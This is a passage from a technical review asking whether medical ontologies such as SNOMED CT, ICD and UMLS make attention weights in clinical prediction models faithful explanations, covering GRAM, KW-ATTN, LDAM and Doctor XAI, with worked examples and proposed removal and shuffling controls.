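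*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that establishing causes requires intervening in the model, not just looking at attention weights. Some clinical teams now do this. *CVTA* (2026) describes a model that predicts values in irregular clinical time series. Setting the attention on the three most attended variables to zero raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), while doing the same to the three least attended variables had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the weights are faithful. The first result is evidence that this model depends on the variables it attends to most. The second was almost guaranteed, since setting a weight to zero changes very little if it was already close to zero. A harder test would check whether attention finds the important variables better than gradients do.

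## The case that medical ontologies make attention interpretable

A discharge summary may call the same illness "type 2 diabetes", "T2DM" and "Diabetes II". An attention layer over raw words treats these as separate positions and may give them weights of, say, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. None would stand out in a heatmap. If software links all three to one concept in a medical ontology, a display can add the weights and show 0.25 for type 2 diabetes.

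Researchers who combine attention with ontologies expect explanations to become easier to read, more stable and more consistent with medical knowledge. *KW-ATTN* (Jang, Bang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the concept "medication" is easier to interpret than "ibuprofen" or "topiramate". *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) says that tying diseases to SNOMED CT keeps its explanations consistent from visit to visit and reduces spurious associations. *GRAM* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) takes interpretation to mean that what a model learns "should align with medical knowledge". Such alignment makes an explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its prediction.

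All three teams also wanted more accurate predictions, especially where data is scarce. Their evidence for accuracy is much stronger than their evidence for interpretability, and readers can easily confuse the two because the same papers report both.

Some of these systems process text, while others use only the codes already in a patient's record. A system that processes text must first match phrases to concepts, and any mistake in matching carries over into the explanation.

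### Building a code's vector from its ancestors

GRAM takes structured codes as input, not text. Like RETAIN, which several of its developers also worked on, it uses a series of visits with a list of codes for each. It predicts either the diagnoses at the next visit or a future diagnosis of heart failure.

Rare diseases are the main difficulty, because a model trained on only a few cases of a disease can't learn a good vector for it. Its training data may include many related diseases, though, so Choi and colleagues build each code's vector partly from the vectors of the broader categories above it. They took the categories from the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which groups ICD codes into a hierarchy.

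Each code and each category has a basic vector, $e$. For code *i*, let $A(i)$ be the set containing the code itself and all its ancestors. The model calculates

$$f(e_i, e_j) = u^\top \tanh\left(W [e_i; e_j] + b\right)$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(e_i, e_j)}}{\sum_{k \in A(i)} e^{f(e_i, e_k)}} \qquad\qquad g_i = \sum_{j \in A(i)} \alpha_{ij} \, e_j$$

where $[e_i; e_j]$ joins two vectors end to end, and $u$, $W$ and $b$ are learned. The final vector, $g_i$, is a weighted average of the code's own vector and those of its ancestors. Suppose a rare lung disease has a weight of 0.1 on its own vector, 0.3 on its parent and 0.6 on the category of all respiratory diseases. The model will then treat it largely as a respiratory disease in general. A recurrent network combines these vectors across visits to make the prediction.

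The table shows some of the results. The first column gives the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the model's top 20 predictions, for fairly rare diagnoses in MIMIC-III (between the 20th and 40th percentiles of frequency). The other columns give the AUC for predicting heart failure in a separate group of 30,727 patients. In GRAM+, training starts from vectors that reflect which codes and categories tend to occur in the same visit.

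| Model | Fairly rare diagnoses | Heart failure, 10% of the training data | Heart failure, all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM+ | 0.179 | 0.797 | 0.845 |
| GRAM | 0.102 | 0.798 | 0.845 |
| GRAM with random ancestors | 0.071 | 0.764 | 0.823 |
| Recurrent network | 0.073 | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| Recurrent network, each code replaced by its parent | 0.133 | 0.780 | 0.826 |

The random-ancestor control uses the same attention mechanism as GRAM but gives each code five ancestors picked at random from the hierarchy. It did worse than a recurrent network with no ontology, so GRAM's advantage comes from real medical relations and not from the added components. However, replacing each code with its parent, which uses no attention, also helped with fairly rare diagnoses. It helped more than GRAM did without the special starting vectors. For the most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III, GRAM+ and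 the recurrent network were almost equal (0.627 and 0.624).

Choi and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for interpretability. First, they plotted the vectors of 2,000 diseases with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. GRAM's vectors formed groups that matched the CCS categories far better than those of the recurrent network or the version with random ancestors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GRAM used the same hierarchy to build the vectors. The vectors of two diseases with the same parent both include a share of that parent's vector, so they tend to lie near each other.

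Second, they examined the weights for four diseases and found a sensible pattern:

- A rare kind of collapsed lung, with only five sibling codes, drew mostly on its highest ancestor.
- A rare disorder of the jaw joint, with 139 siblings, gave more weight to its parent, which could learn from all of them.
- Ordinary high blood pressure, which is very common and has two siblings, relied mainly on its own vector.
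- Flu vaccination, fairly common with 103 siblings, resembled the jaw disorder but leaned slightly more on its own vector.

These weights help explain how GRAM represents a disease, but they don't explain a prediction about a patient. The formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ contains only the vectors of the code and its ancestors, so after training, everyone with high blood pressure gets the same weights for that code, whatever else is in their record. A doctor who wants to know why one patient has a high predicted risk of heart failure would need something like RETAIN's contribution formula.

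A model's agreement with an ontology may not always be desirable. Cheong, Yin and colleagues, in *Adaptive Integration of Categorical and Multi-relational Ontologies with EHR Data*, point out that ontologies group concepts to suit the purposes they were built for. In CCS, type 1 and type 2 diabetes share a parent, which pushes a model to give them similar vectors. But the two diseases need different treatment and rarely appear in the same patient's record. Their system, ADORE, which also takes structured codes as input, lets a category have several vectors, one for each "sense", and uses attention to choose among them. It also adds relations from SNOMED CT, such as the body part a disease affects. Cheong and colleagues say that the resulting attention values make the model easier to interpret. Their diabetes example weakens the simpler argument for GRAM's maps, since a model that matched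 CCS perfectly would miss a difference that matters to doctors.

### Separate attention for each level of the ICD hierarchy

Falis, Pajak and colleagues (2019), in *Ontological attention ensembles for capturing semantic concepts in ICD code prediction*, took the idea from GRAM and applied it to text. Their model reads discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and assigns ICD-9 codes. It has a convolutional encoder and label-wise attention, much like CAML, but it also computes attention weights for the categories above each code. For code 425.11 (hypertrophic obstructive cardiomyopathy), the parent is 425 (cardiomyopathy) and the grandparent is 420–429 (other forms of heart disease). The model produces a separate summary of the note for each level and combines all three:

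$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sigma\left(W_\ell \, [v_{\text{code}}; v_{\text{parent}}; v_{\text{grandparent}}] + b_\ell\right)$$

Codes on the same branch share the attention of their parent and grandparent, so a rare code can benefit from notes about its relatives. Sharing also saves memory, because the model needs 10,275 learned attention vectors, compared with 17,858 if each of the 8,929 codes had two of its own.

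Falis and colleagues measured performance mainly by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the codes and so counts a rare code as much as a common one. Over 3,912 codes, it rose from 0.218 for the best earlier model to 0.245. Micro-F1, which common codes dominate, stayed at about 0.50. The team then removed or changed parts of the model:

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Attention for code, parent and grandparent | 0.245 |
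| Two sets of weights per code, no ontology | 0.242 |
| One set of weights per code, no ontology | 0.234 |
| Ancestors connected at random | 0.231 |
| Best earlier model | 0.218 |

The ontology accounts for little of the improvement. A model with two sets of weights per code and no ontology scored only 0.003 lower. Other changes, such as more convolutional filters and extra weight on rare codes during training, each raised the score by about 0.01. As with GRAM, the random version did worse than having no ontology, so codes should share attention only with related codes.

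The evidence on interpretability is more interesting. Falis and colleagues called a word a keyword if its attention weight was more than 17 times what it would be if all words had equal weight. In a summary of 1,500 words, that means a weight above about 1.1%. They counted the keywords for each predicted code across the whole training set. For cancer that had spread to the brain or spinal cord, the most frequent ones included:

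- "cancer", "ca" and "tumor" at the grandparent level;
- "metastatic", "metastases" and "metastasis" at the parent level;
- "brain", "craniotomy" and "frontal" at the level of the code itself.

The words highlighted for the code for cancer that had spread to bone, at the code's own level of the hierarchy, were "bone", "spine" and "back". If the model picked the wrong code for a cancer that had spread, a coder might see from the highlights at the three levels that it had identified the cancer and its spread but not the correct site. Ordinary label-wise attention gives only one set of highlighted words per code, which makes such a mistake harder to trace.

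A further analysis supports this division between levels. In the model without an ontology, codes with the same parent had learned similar attention vectors, although the model was not given the relationships between codes. After the team added attention for parents and grandparents, most of this similarity disappeared from the codes' own vectors, apparently because the higher levels now captured what the codes had in common.

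The pattern doesn't always hold. For the grandparent category of high blood pressure, attention fell most often on "hypertension", but the parent, essential hypertension, had no useful keywords, so its highlights wouldn't help a coder. For the codes below it, attention fell on "hypertension" again, along with words that distinguished the codes from one another, such as "urgency" and "hemorrhage" for the malignant form.

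Counting keywords over a whole training set gives much better evidence than one hand-picked heatmap. But Falis and colleagues do not report the same count for the version with random ancestors, which would show how much of the pattern the ontology produced. No coders or doctors rated the highlights. The three highlights also leave out $W_\ell$, which determines how much each level affects the prediction.

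*A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text* (2020), which introduced LAAT, also describes a version that uses the ICD hierarchy to predict rare codes. Its macro-F1 was 0.8 percentage points higher than that of ordinary LAAT. This is again a gain in accuracy, and it gives no reason to think the attention weights became easier to interpret.

### Attention to words and concepts together

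KW-ATTN also takes text as input, but Jang and colleagues tested it on online posts and questions rather than clinical notes. The tasks were to detect whether a patient needed health information, using 853 posts from a cancer forum, and to identify the topic of questions from Yahoo Answers.

The model gives each position in the text two vectors, $h_t$ for the word and $h_t^c$ for its concept. It calculates an ordinary attention weight, $\alpha_t$, for the position, and then a second number between 0 and 1 that divides this weight between word and concept:

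$$p_t = \sigma\left(w_p [h_t; h_t^c] + b_p\right) \qquad\qquad s = \sum_t \alpha_t \left((1 - p_t)\, h_t + p_t\, h_t^c\right)$$

If "ibuprofen" has an attention weight of 0.4 and $p_t$ is 0.7, the concept "medication" gets 0.28 and the word gets 0.12. Jang and colleagues want to show whether the model relied on a particular word or on the whole class it belongs to. When a model attends to "football", ordinary attention doesn't show whether any other sport would have done as well. The split therefore adds information to a heatmap. But both vectors come from a recurrent encoder, which mixes information between positions.

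For the cancer forum, the team took concepts either from the UMLS or from BabelNet, a general-purpose network of concepts. The UMLS concepts were its 134 semantic types, which are very broad classes. A program called MetaMap assigned them automatically, with mixed results. It correctly labeled "stage 3 ovarian cancer" as a neoplastic process but mislabeled "mom" as a quantitative concept. The model can learn to give a wrong concept little weight, but if it doesn't, the explanation will be confusing.

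Adding concepts improved classification of the forum posts. Macro-F1 was 0.706 with attention to words alone, 0.721 with BabelNet and 0.727 with the UMLS. UMLS concepts also raised the score of BERT, a language model fine-tuned for the task, from 0.735 to 0.744. On Yahoo Answers, concepts raised the recurrent network's score from 0.557 to 0.605 but did not help fine-tuned BERT, which scored 0.698 without them and 0.695 with them. Jang and colleagues suggest that BERT's training on Wikipedia already covers general topics well enough, but covers medicine less well.

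They also compared how much the attention on each concept varied between occurrences. It varied less for UMLS concepts than for BabelNet concepts, and they conclude that the model used the UMLS more consistently. This is one of the few attempts to measure anything like stability, but it omits the most important comparison, between concepts and raw words. Average attention was also lower for UMLS concepts, which by itself tends to reduce the variation. The team also did not check whether concept weights stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random seed, a check that Wiegreffe and Pinter ran for word weights.

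KW-ATTN has the best evidence on readability because the team tested its explanations on readers. They took 200 Yahoo Answers texts that both KW-ATTN and an ordinary attention model had classified correctly. Paid online workers saw the predicted topic and an explanation made of the items with the most attention. An explanation with concepts might read "java as a(n) object-oriented programming language". Five workers judged each explanation, saying whether they would assign that topic and how confident they were.

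| Explanation | Workers who accepted the topic (out of 5) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Six words | 4.70 | 4.15 |
| Six words with their concepts | 4.82 | 4.40 |
| Three words with their concepts | 4.77 | 4.31 |
| Six items, with the concept replacing the word if it had more weight | 4.74 | 4.22 |

The workers were significantly more confident when they saw words together with concepts, even with only three words instead of six. Replacing words with concepts made no significant difference, so the benefit seems to come from seeing both.

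However, a short definition of "java" would probably make people more confident that a text is about computers whether or not the model had used the concept. The workers also judged only correct predictions, and higher confidence helps only when the prediction is right. The team restricted the test to general topics because they used online workers, so there is no comparable result for doctors or for UMLS concepts.

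### Scoring words against classes and disease names

The most literal way to use an ontology is to calculate how relevant each word is to each class in it. An ontology attention layer, a design from 2024, does this for clinical text. The same language model encodes the note and the names of the classes, such as "disease", "drug" and "symptom". In simplified form, the relevance of word *t* to class *c* and the word's new vector are

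$$r_{t,c} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_c / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{q_t \cdot k_{c'} / \sqrt{d}}} \qquad\qquad x_t' = x_t + \sum_c r_{t,c}\, v_c$$

where $q_t$ comes from the word, $k_c$ and $v_c$ come from the class, and $d$ is the length of $q_t$ and $k_c$.

A word's ontology relevance weights sum to one over the classes, while ordinary attention weights sum to one over the words. "Furosemide" might have a relevance of 0.8 to "drug" and 0.1 to "disease". These values show how strongly the model associates the word with each class, but not how much the word matters compared with other words in the note.

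The layer's task is named entity recognition, marking the words that name things such as diseases and drugs. In that task, relevance to a class is nearly the answer, so the scores are a natural explanation. They explain a prediction of heart failure or death less well, because knowing that "furosemide" is a drug explains very little about the patient's risk. The experiments with this layer measured only how well it recognized entities. The gains on Chinese clinical text were small, and the layer did not beat the plain language model on English abstracts.

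Niu, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Label Dependent Attention Model for Disease Risk Prediction*, score words by their relevance to the names of the diseases the model predicts. Their model, LDAM, reads hospital discharge notes together with 17 measurements taken over time, such as heart rate, and predicts 25 conditions. They considered using a knowledge graph but found that their 25 labels did not readily form one. They relied on a clinical language model instead, expecting it to give similar vectors to words and disease names with similar meanings. The scores are

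$$G = \frac{f(E^M)^\top f(E^Y)}{\sqrt{F}}$$

where $E^M$ contains the vectors for the words in the note, $E^Y$ contains the vectors for the disease names, and $f$ is a learned layer that reduces both to length $F$. $G$ therefore has one row for each word and one column for each disease. A convolution and a pooling step then reduce each row to a single score, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights.

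Because of that last reduction, each word has one weight for all 25 diseases, whereas CAML gives it a different weight for each code. A dark highlight shows that the word was relevant to something on the list, which might be a disease the patient doesn't have. The weights on the 17 measurements depend only on the names of the measurements and diseases, so they are the same for every patient, like the weights in GRAM.

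Using disease names made little difference to accuracy. With the same language model and only the notes as input, the AUC over all patients and conditions was 0.888 with the names, compared with 0.885 for attention that ignored them. Adding the measurements raised it to 0.904.

The evidence that the weights are interpretable consists of passages from the notes of three randomly chosen patients. For the first patient, who had bleeding in the digestive tract, LDAM highlighted every phrase the team considered relevant, including "erythema granularity friability" (signs of an inflamed stomach lining), while two other models missed some. But Niu and colleagues counted the top 50% of words as important, and a method that highlights half of a note will often include the right phrases.

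*Label-dependent and event-guided interpretable disease risk prediction using EHRs* (Niu, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a companion model, LERP, which also takes discharge notes as input. It compares each word with the names of diseases and of the treatments and drugs the patient received. Adding the treatments and drugs slightly lowered the AUC, from 0.9013 to 0.9001, which the team accepted in return for what they describe as better explanations. For a patient with coronary disease and an irregular heartbeat, the full model gave more attention to "amiodarone" (a drug for heart rhythm problems) and "hypotensive". This evidence again comes from three patients, and Niu and colleagues say they plan to have experts mark the relevant words so that they can measure interpretability properly.

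Weights like these are likely to look right to a doctor because they favor words that resemble the name of a disease or its treatment. Text similarity, which works on much the same principle, did as well as CAML in the physician's ratings. LDAM and LERP have an advantage over text similarity because they use their weights to make predictions. But a highlight on "amiodarone" would look equally sensible even if the rest of the model made little use of the word.

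### Disease scores from standard concepts

Other systems score each medical concept by combining attention weights with other values. *LATTE* (2023) describes a model that estimates when a patient first developed a disease. Its input is the standard concepts recorded at each visit, some of them from the UMLS. The model calculates the "evidence" for a concept at a visit by multiplying the concept's value in the record, a weight for the concept, and the attention weight of the visit.

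For one patient, the model placed the start of heart failure at the fifth visit, and its top three pieces of evidence were two entries for congestive heart failure and one for furosemide. A list like this is much easier to read than a heatmap over thousands of words, but the two heart failure entries mainly show that the diagnosis was already in the record. For a patient with no recorded heart failure, the top items were "hydrops", "wheezing" and "anti-arrhythmic agent". The paper describes these as mostly irrelevant to heart failure and treats that as a good sign. A cardiologist might disagree, since heart failure can cause wheezing when fluid builds up in the lungs, and many people with heart failure take drugs for their heart rhythm.

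TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid, from March 2026, takes the idea further. It predicts death among intensive care patients in MIMIC-III and reads structured ICD codes, along with the time between visits and facts such as age. Jafari and colleagues prepare a vector for each code in four steps:

1. They map the code to one or more SNOMED CT concepts. Fewer than 3% of the diagnosis records have no match.
2. A clinical language model turns the description of each concept into a vector.
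3. They connect the concepts in a graph and give each connection a weight of 1.0 if one concept is a type of the other, 0.8 if they are synonyms or associated, and 0.5 otherwise. An algorithm called GraphSAGE then produces a second vector for each concept from its neighbors in the graph.
4. They join the two vectors, average them over the code's concepts, and freeze the result so that training can't change it.

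The weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 measure how closely two concepts are related, not how relevant either one is to death. The team built the graph without any information about deaths. They report that moderate changes to these weights made little difference, but give no figures.

The prediction itself works much as in RETAIN, with an attention weight, $\alpha_t$, for each visit and a second set of weights, $\beta_t$, for the coordinates of its vector. Although the paper describes this as attention to visits and diseases, no attention weight belongs to a single disease. The disease scores come from a separate formula:

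$$C_d(t) = \alpha_t \, \lVert e_d \rVert \qquad\qquad S_d = \sum_t C_d(t) \qquad\qquad \hat{S}_d = \frac{S_d}{\max_k S_k}$$

Here $\lVert e_d \rVert$ is the length of the frozen vector for disease *d*. A disease scores highly if it appears in visits with a lot of attention, if it appears in many visits, or if its vector is long. Since the vectors are the same for every patient, two diseases recorded at the same visit always rank in the same order for that visit.

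The system then calls a disease "severe" if $\hat{S}_d$ is above 0.70, "moderate" if it is above 0.40, and "mild" otherwise. Because the system divides each score by the largest one, the top disease always gets 1, so every patient with a recorded diagnosis has at least one "severe" disease, even if their predicted risk of death is very low. Jafari and colleagues explain that the labels refer to importance in the model, not clinical severity, but a busy doctor could easily misread them.

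The predictive results are good. The table compares the model with four others and with versions of itself that lack one component. F2 is similar to F1 but gives more weight to finding the patients who die.

| Model | AUC | F2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Med-BERT | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BEHRT | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| TA-RNN | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
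| GRU-D | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Hybrid without continuous-time encoding | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Hybrid without contextual feature attention | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Hybrid without temporal attention | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Hybrid without structured feature embeddings | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.02 over five random seeds. Its improvement over TA-RNN, the model it builds on, was statistically significant, but its lead over Med-BERT was only as large as that standard deviation. Removing the structured feature embeddings, which appear to be the SNOMED CT vectors, reduced performance the most. But those vectors also contain the language model's encoding of each description, so the experiment doesn't show how much the relations in SNOMED CT contributed. Testing a version with a randomly connected graph, like the controls for GRAM and the ICD hierarchy,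 would have helped to show this.

As evidence of interpretability, the paper presents charts and a sample dashboard for a few representative patients. Jafari and colleagues observe that the top-ranked diseases are often known causes of death in intensive care. They also say that SNOMED CT made the explanations more consistent than those of purely data-driven attention, but they report no measurement of consistency for either. They call the explanations faithful because the model generates them itself, but they don't support this with a removal test. They leave evaluation by clinical experts to future work.

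## Whether ontology relevance shows what the model relied on

Ontology-based displays rank words, codes or concepts by how closely they relate to a disease. To judge whether such a ranking also shows what the model relied on, we need to keep three numbers apart for each word in a note:

- the attention weight;
- the ontology relevance score, which measures how closely an ontology ties the word to a condition or class;
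- the change in the prediction when someone removes the word and runs the model again.

Many relevance scores don't require a trained model at all. Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), in *Doctor XAI*, compare ICD-9 codes with a common measure called Wu-Palmer similarity:

$$\text{WuP}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\, d(L, R)}{d(c_1, L) + d(c_2, L) + 2\, d(L, R)}$$

Here $L$ is the lowest category that contains both codes, $R$ is the top of the hierarchy, and $d$ counts the steps between two points. If two codes are one step below a shared category, and that category is three steps from the top, their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. This score depends only on ICD-9, so by itself it can't show what a model relied on, since it is the same for every patient and every model, including a model that ignores both codes.

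Scores that a model learns during training, like those in LDAM, depend on the model, but its later layers may make little use of them.

A similar gap exists inside the model. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, look for medical concepts in a recurrent network's internal vectors. They collect the vectors for cases with and without a concept and train a linear classifier to separate them, which gives a direction, $v_C$, for the concept. They then calculate two quantities:

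$$\text{presence} = \frac{a^\top v_C}{\lVert a \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{influence} = \nabla h(a)^\top v_C$$

where $a$ is the internal vector and $h$ is the rest of the network. Presence measures how far the vector points in the concept's direction, and influence measures how much the output would change if the vector moved slightly that way. In practice they track changes in presence over time.

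A test of this used artificial data with two concepts and two labels, where each concept determined one label. The classifiers found both concepts in the network, but for each label, only the concept that determined it had an influence clearly different from zero. A model can therefore represent a medical concept without using it for a given prediction.

### Adding relevance to the three-word note

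Suppose a developer wants the readmission model to attend more to medical terms. An ontology gives "furosemide" a relevance of 1 to heart failure and gives "discharged" and "alone" a relevance of 0. The developer adds three times the relevance to each attention score, so the score for "furosemide" rises from 0 to 3. If the word vectors stay fixed, the results are:

| Word | Relevance | Attention weight before | Attention weight after | Contribution after | Probability without the word |
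|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| discharged | 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| alone | 0 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| furosemide | 1 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.76 |

"Furosemide" now has two thirds of the attention weight but still adds nothing to the weighted sum, because its push on the output is still 0. The sum falls from 1.07 to 0.39, and the predicted chance of readmission falls from 74% to about 60%. A cardiologist would probably prefer the new heatmap, but it makes the drug look like the main reason for the predicted risk. The drug's only effect is to lower that risk by taking weight from the other two words. Deleting "furosemide" would raise the prediction to 76%, because its weight would go back to those words.

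In practice, the developer would train the model with the bonus, and training could change the vectors. A position with a large weight has more effect on the output, so training may well make its vector more informative. If the push of "furosemide" became 2 and everything else stayed the same, the word would contribute 1.33 and the prediction would be 85%. Deleting the word would then lower the prediction to 76%. "Furosemide" has the same relevance and attention weight in both versions, but deleting it moves the prediction in opposite directions. The developer has to test the trained model to find out which version training produced.

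### When an ontology limits what the model can use

Supporters of ontologies can fairly reply that adding a bonus to the attention scores is a weak way to use an ontology, because every word can still affect the prediction. A stricter design could give the classifier only the medical concepts that software finds in the text. A display of those concepts would then cover everything the model could use, and a ward's template heading could affect the prediction only by changing which concepts the software found.

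The best argument for ontology-based explanations is that they show what the model relied on, and this is true for some models. For example, software might turn a note into a list of SNOMED CT concepts, each marked present or absent, and a logistic regression might predict from that list alone. Each concept has one coefficient, so the explanation can show exactly how much it added to or subtracted from the model's score. Even then, a concept might be a proxy for something else. If only one ward's note template mentions fall risk, that concept may indicate which ward the patient was in.

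Most attention models are less strict. The lung cancer model of Paolo and colleagues gives its predictor only words that belong to one of 25 medical types, and discards sentences that contain none. But a transformer computes the vectors for those words using the surrounding text too, and the team relies on this to make up for the discarded context. The vector for a drug name may therefore contain information from words the model appears to have left out.

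The medical types affected this model's performance. When the team trained the language model only to separate medical terms from other text, without distinguishing the types, the concordance index fell from 0.639 to 0.499, no better than chance. Randomly discarding some correctly identified terms reduced it to 0.563. The types evidently made the vectors more useful, but these results don't show which type mattered for a particular patient.

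The restriction also fails when the classifier has a second route from the text to the prediction. In *Exploiting ontologies for deep learning*, Raaijmakers and Brewster describe a model for judging the sentiment of reviews that computes attention over emotion labels from an ontology, such as "anger" and "disgust", and joins the result to an ordinary vector for the whole text. The classifier could rely mostly on the text vector, and the emotion scores might still look convincing. Raaijmakers and Brewster left evaluation of the explanations to future work.

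Relevance scores can also help developers find odd cues, if the developers separately measure how much the model relies on each word. If deleting a word changes the prediction a lot, but the ontology doesn't link that word to anything related to the outcome, developers should find out why the model relies on it.

Mincu and colleagues' experiment on MIMIC-III shows what such a check might find. Their network predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from 70,770 features of structured records. They hid features and measured how the output changed. The feature with the largest average effect was the presence of a Bair Hugger, a blanket for warming patients, followed by two entries about nitric oxide treatment. None of these is among the risk factors the team had defined as concepts, which were certain painkillers and antibiotics (a sign of infection). The blanket's use may simply indicate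 that a patient recently had surgery or was very ill. The team also warns that the method's behavior on such sparse and varied data is not well understood.

A low relevance score is only a reason to look more closely. "Alone" has no ontology relevance to heart failure in the three-word note, but a patient who lives alone may well be more likely to return to the hospital.

### How a sensible display can hide an odd cue

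An ontology can also make an odd cue harder to notice. Suppose a note has two items, "furosemide" and a heading that only one ward's template uses, and both have an attention score of 0. Without the ontology, each gets half of the weight, and the heading shows up clearly in a heatmap. With the same bonus as before, "furosemide" gets 95% of the weight and the heading gets 5%.

Now suppose training has given the heading a push of 40 and "furosemide" a push of 0.2. The heading contributes 1.90 to the sum and the drug 0.19, so the model predicts an 89% chance of readmission, almost entirely because of the heading. The heatmap would be dark on "furosemide", and a display limited to medical concepts would omit the heading. A removal test would expose the problem, because the prediction drops to 55% without the heading.

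One of the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of pronouns compensated for the pronouns' low weights with large pushes, so a push of 40 is less contrived than it may seem. An LSTM could also carry information from the heading into the vector at "furosemide", and the vector at the highlighted position would then identify the ward.

Medical reviewers are unlikely to catch this by reading the heatmap, because it would look right to an experienced doctor. A sensible-looking display is weaker evidence about the model the more closely it was designed to follow medical knowledge.

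### Ontologies applied after prediction

Some systems leave the model alone and use medical categories only to explain its output. Paolo and colleagues do this when they rank their 25 types, which two experts helped define for lung cancer and which are not a formal ontology. The relevance of type *k* is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{o=1}^{n_k} \bar{w}_o$$

where $n_k$ is the number of times the type occurs and $\bar{w}_o$ is the average attention weight of the words in occurrence *o*. Other illnesses and tumor histology scored highly, but so did the patient's weight and height. The team takes this as a sign that the model captures "diverse predictive signals".

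Height may score highly because the formula uses only the weights that words receive within their own sentence, not the weight of the sentence itself. A short sentence that gives just a patient's height and body weight has few medical terms to share the attention, so each will get a large share even if the model gives the sentence little weight. To find out whether height matters to the model, the team could delete every mention of it and run the model again.

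*Semantic Enrichment of Explanations of AI Models for Healthcare* (Corbucci, Monreale and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for adding information from a patient's notes to an explanation based only on the features a model received. The method uses medical ontologies and text embeddings to find related information in the notes. In experiments with a human expert, it showed promise at identifying relevant information about patients' diseases, which could help a doctor judge whether a prediction is reasonable. But if the model never received the notes, the information added from them cannot have been a reason for the prediction.

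Doctor XAI uses an ontology more productively, because it queries the model. It explains a recurrent network that reads the ICD-9 codes from a patient's past visits and predicts the diagnoses at the next one. The method works as follows:

1. It finds the *k* real patients whose histories are most similar to the patient's, using Wu-Palmer similarity between codes.
2. It makes altered copies of these histories. For each copy it picks a code at random and removes every code with the same prefix. If it picks 276.4, for example, it also removes 276.1 and 276.2, since all three are disorders of fluid, electrolyte or acid-base balance.
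3. It runs the network on the altered histories and records the predictions.
4. It trains a decision tree to imitate those predictions and turns the tree's path for the original patient into a rule.

Panigutti and colleagues tried this on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-III. They measured fidelity, which is how well the tree's predictions matched the network's on altered histories the tree had not seen. A fidelity of 1 is a perfect match.

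| Use of the ontology | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To choose similar patients and to remove codes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| To choose similar patients only | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With 10 similar patients, the benefit came entirely from removing related codes together, and with 50 it almost disappeared. The comparison may favor the full method somewhat, because each tree was tested on histories generated in the same way as its training histories, and some kinds of alteration may make the network's predictions easier to imitate. A tree can also match those predictions without computing them in the same way. However, the rules do depend on how the network responded to changes in its input, unlike the relevance scores described so far.

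An ontology could improve removal tests on clinical notes, where repeated mentions of a diagnosis can hide the model's reliance on it. The tester could use the ontology to find every wording of the diagnosis, delete them all at once, and check whether the model's output changes.

### Controls for models with a built-in ontology

When a model uses an ontology to compute its prediction, researchers can shuffle the ontology and see what changes. *GRAM*'s random ancestors were one such control. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), on knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, describes two ways to shuffle the links. One breaks every link into its two ends and pairs the ends again at random. The other repeatedly swaps the endpoints of two links, which preserves the number of links into and out of each concept. The second is the better control for a medical ontology, where a few broad concepts have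 very many links, because it changes only which concepts are connected.

Shuffling a graph's links is more informative than leaving them out. *KAT-GNN* (Lin, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) predicts heart disease and death from structured records. It adds links between closely related concepts in SNOMED CT, and between items that appear together in visits more often than chance would predict, and reports that this added knowledge contributed significantly to performance. But comparing results with and without the extra links can't show whether the medical relations helped or whether any extra links would have done as well. A shuffled graph can distinguish these explanations. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a study of how cells respond to drugs, reports that shuffling the links lowered performance from 0.708 to 0.537, below that of models with no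 graph.

To find out whether a particular trained model depends on medical relations, researchers have to freeze the model and then shuffle the ontology. If they shuffle it before training, the model can learn to work around the change, so comparing it with a model trained on the real ontology shows whether medical relations help a model learn.

Another control changes the relevance scores and leaves the note unchanged. In the three-word example, setting the relevance of "furosemide" back to 0 moves the prediction from 60% to 74%, so the model responds to the score. The log-odds experiment of Jain and colleagues did much the same with whole sets of attention weights. If replacing the relevance scores with those of an unrelated disease barely changes the predictions, the scores explain little. A large change, like the one in the example, shows that the scores affect the predictions, but not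 that the model uses the meaning of the high-scoring words.

The most direct control is to delete the high-relevance words and compare the result with deleting the same number of low-relevance words, ideally ones with similar attention weights. If the prediction stays about the same without the high-relevance words but changes greatly without the low-relevance ones, the display is misleading.

Chen, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Import What You Need*, build a with-and-without comparison into training. Their system prepares short packages of medical knowledge without using any patient outcomes, and then decides at each hospital visit whether to add one. To train this decision, it runs the same network with and without the package and compares the errors:

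$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}(\text{without}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{with})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error for the next visit's diagnoses. There is also a penalty for packages that add many new concepts. *SalKG* (2021) describes a similar comparison for question answering, between a model that uses a knowledge graph and one that doesn't.

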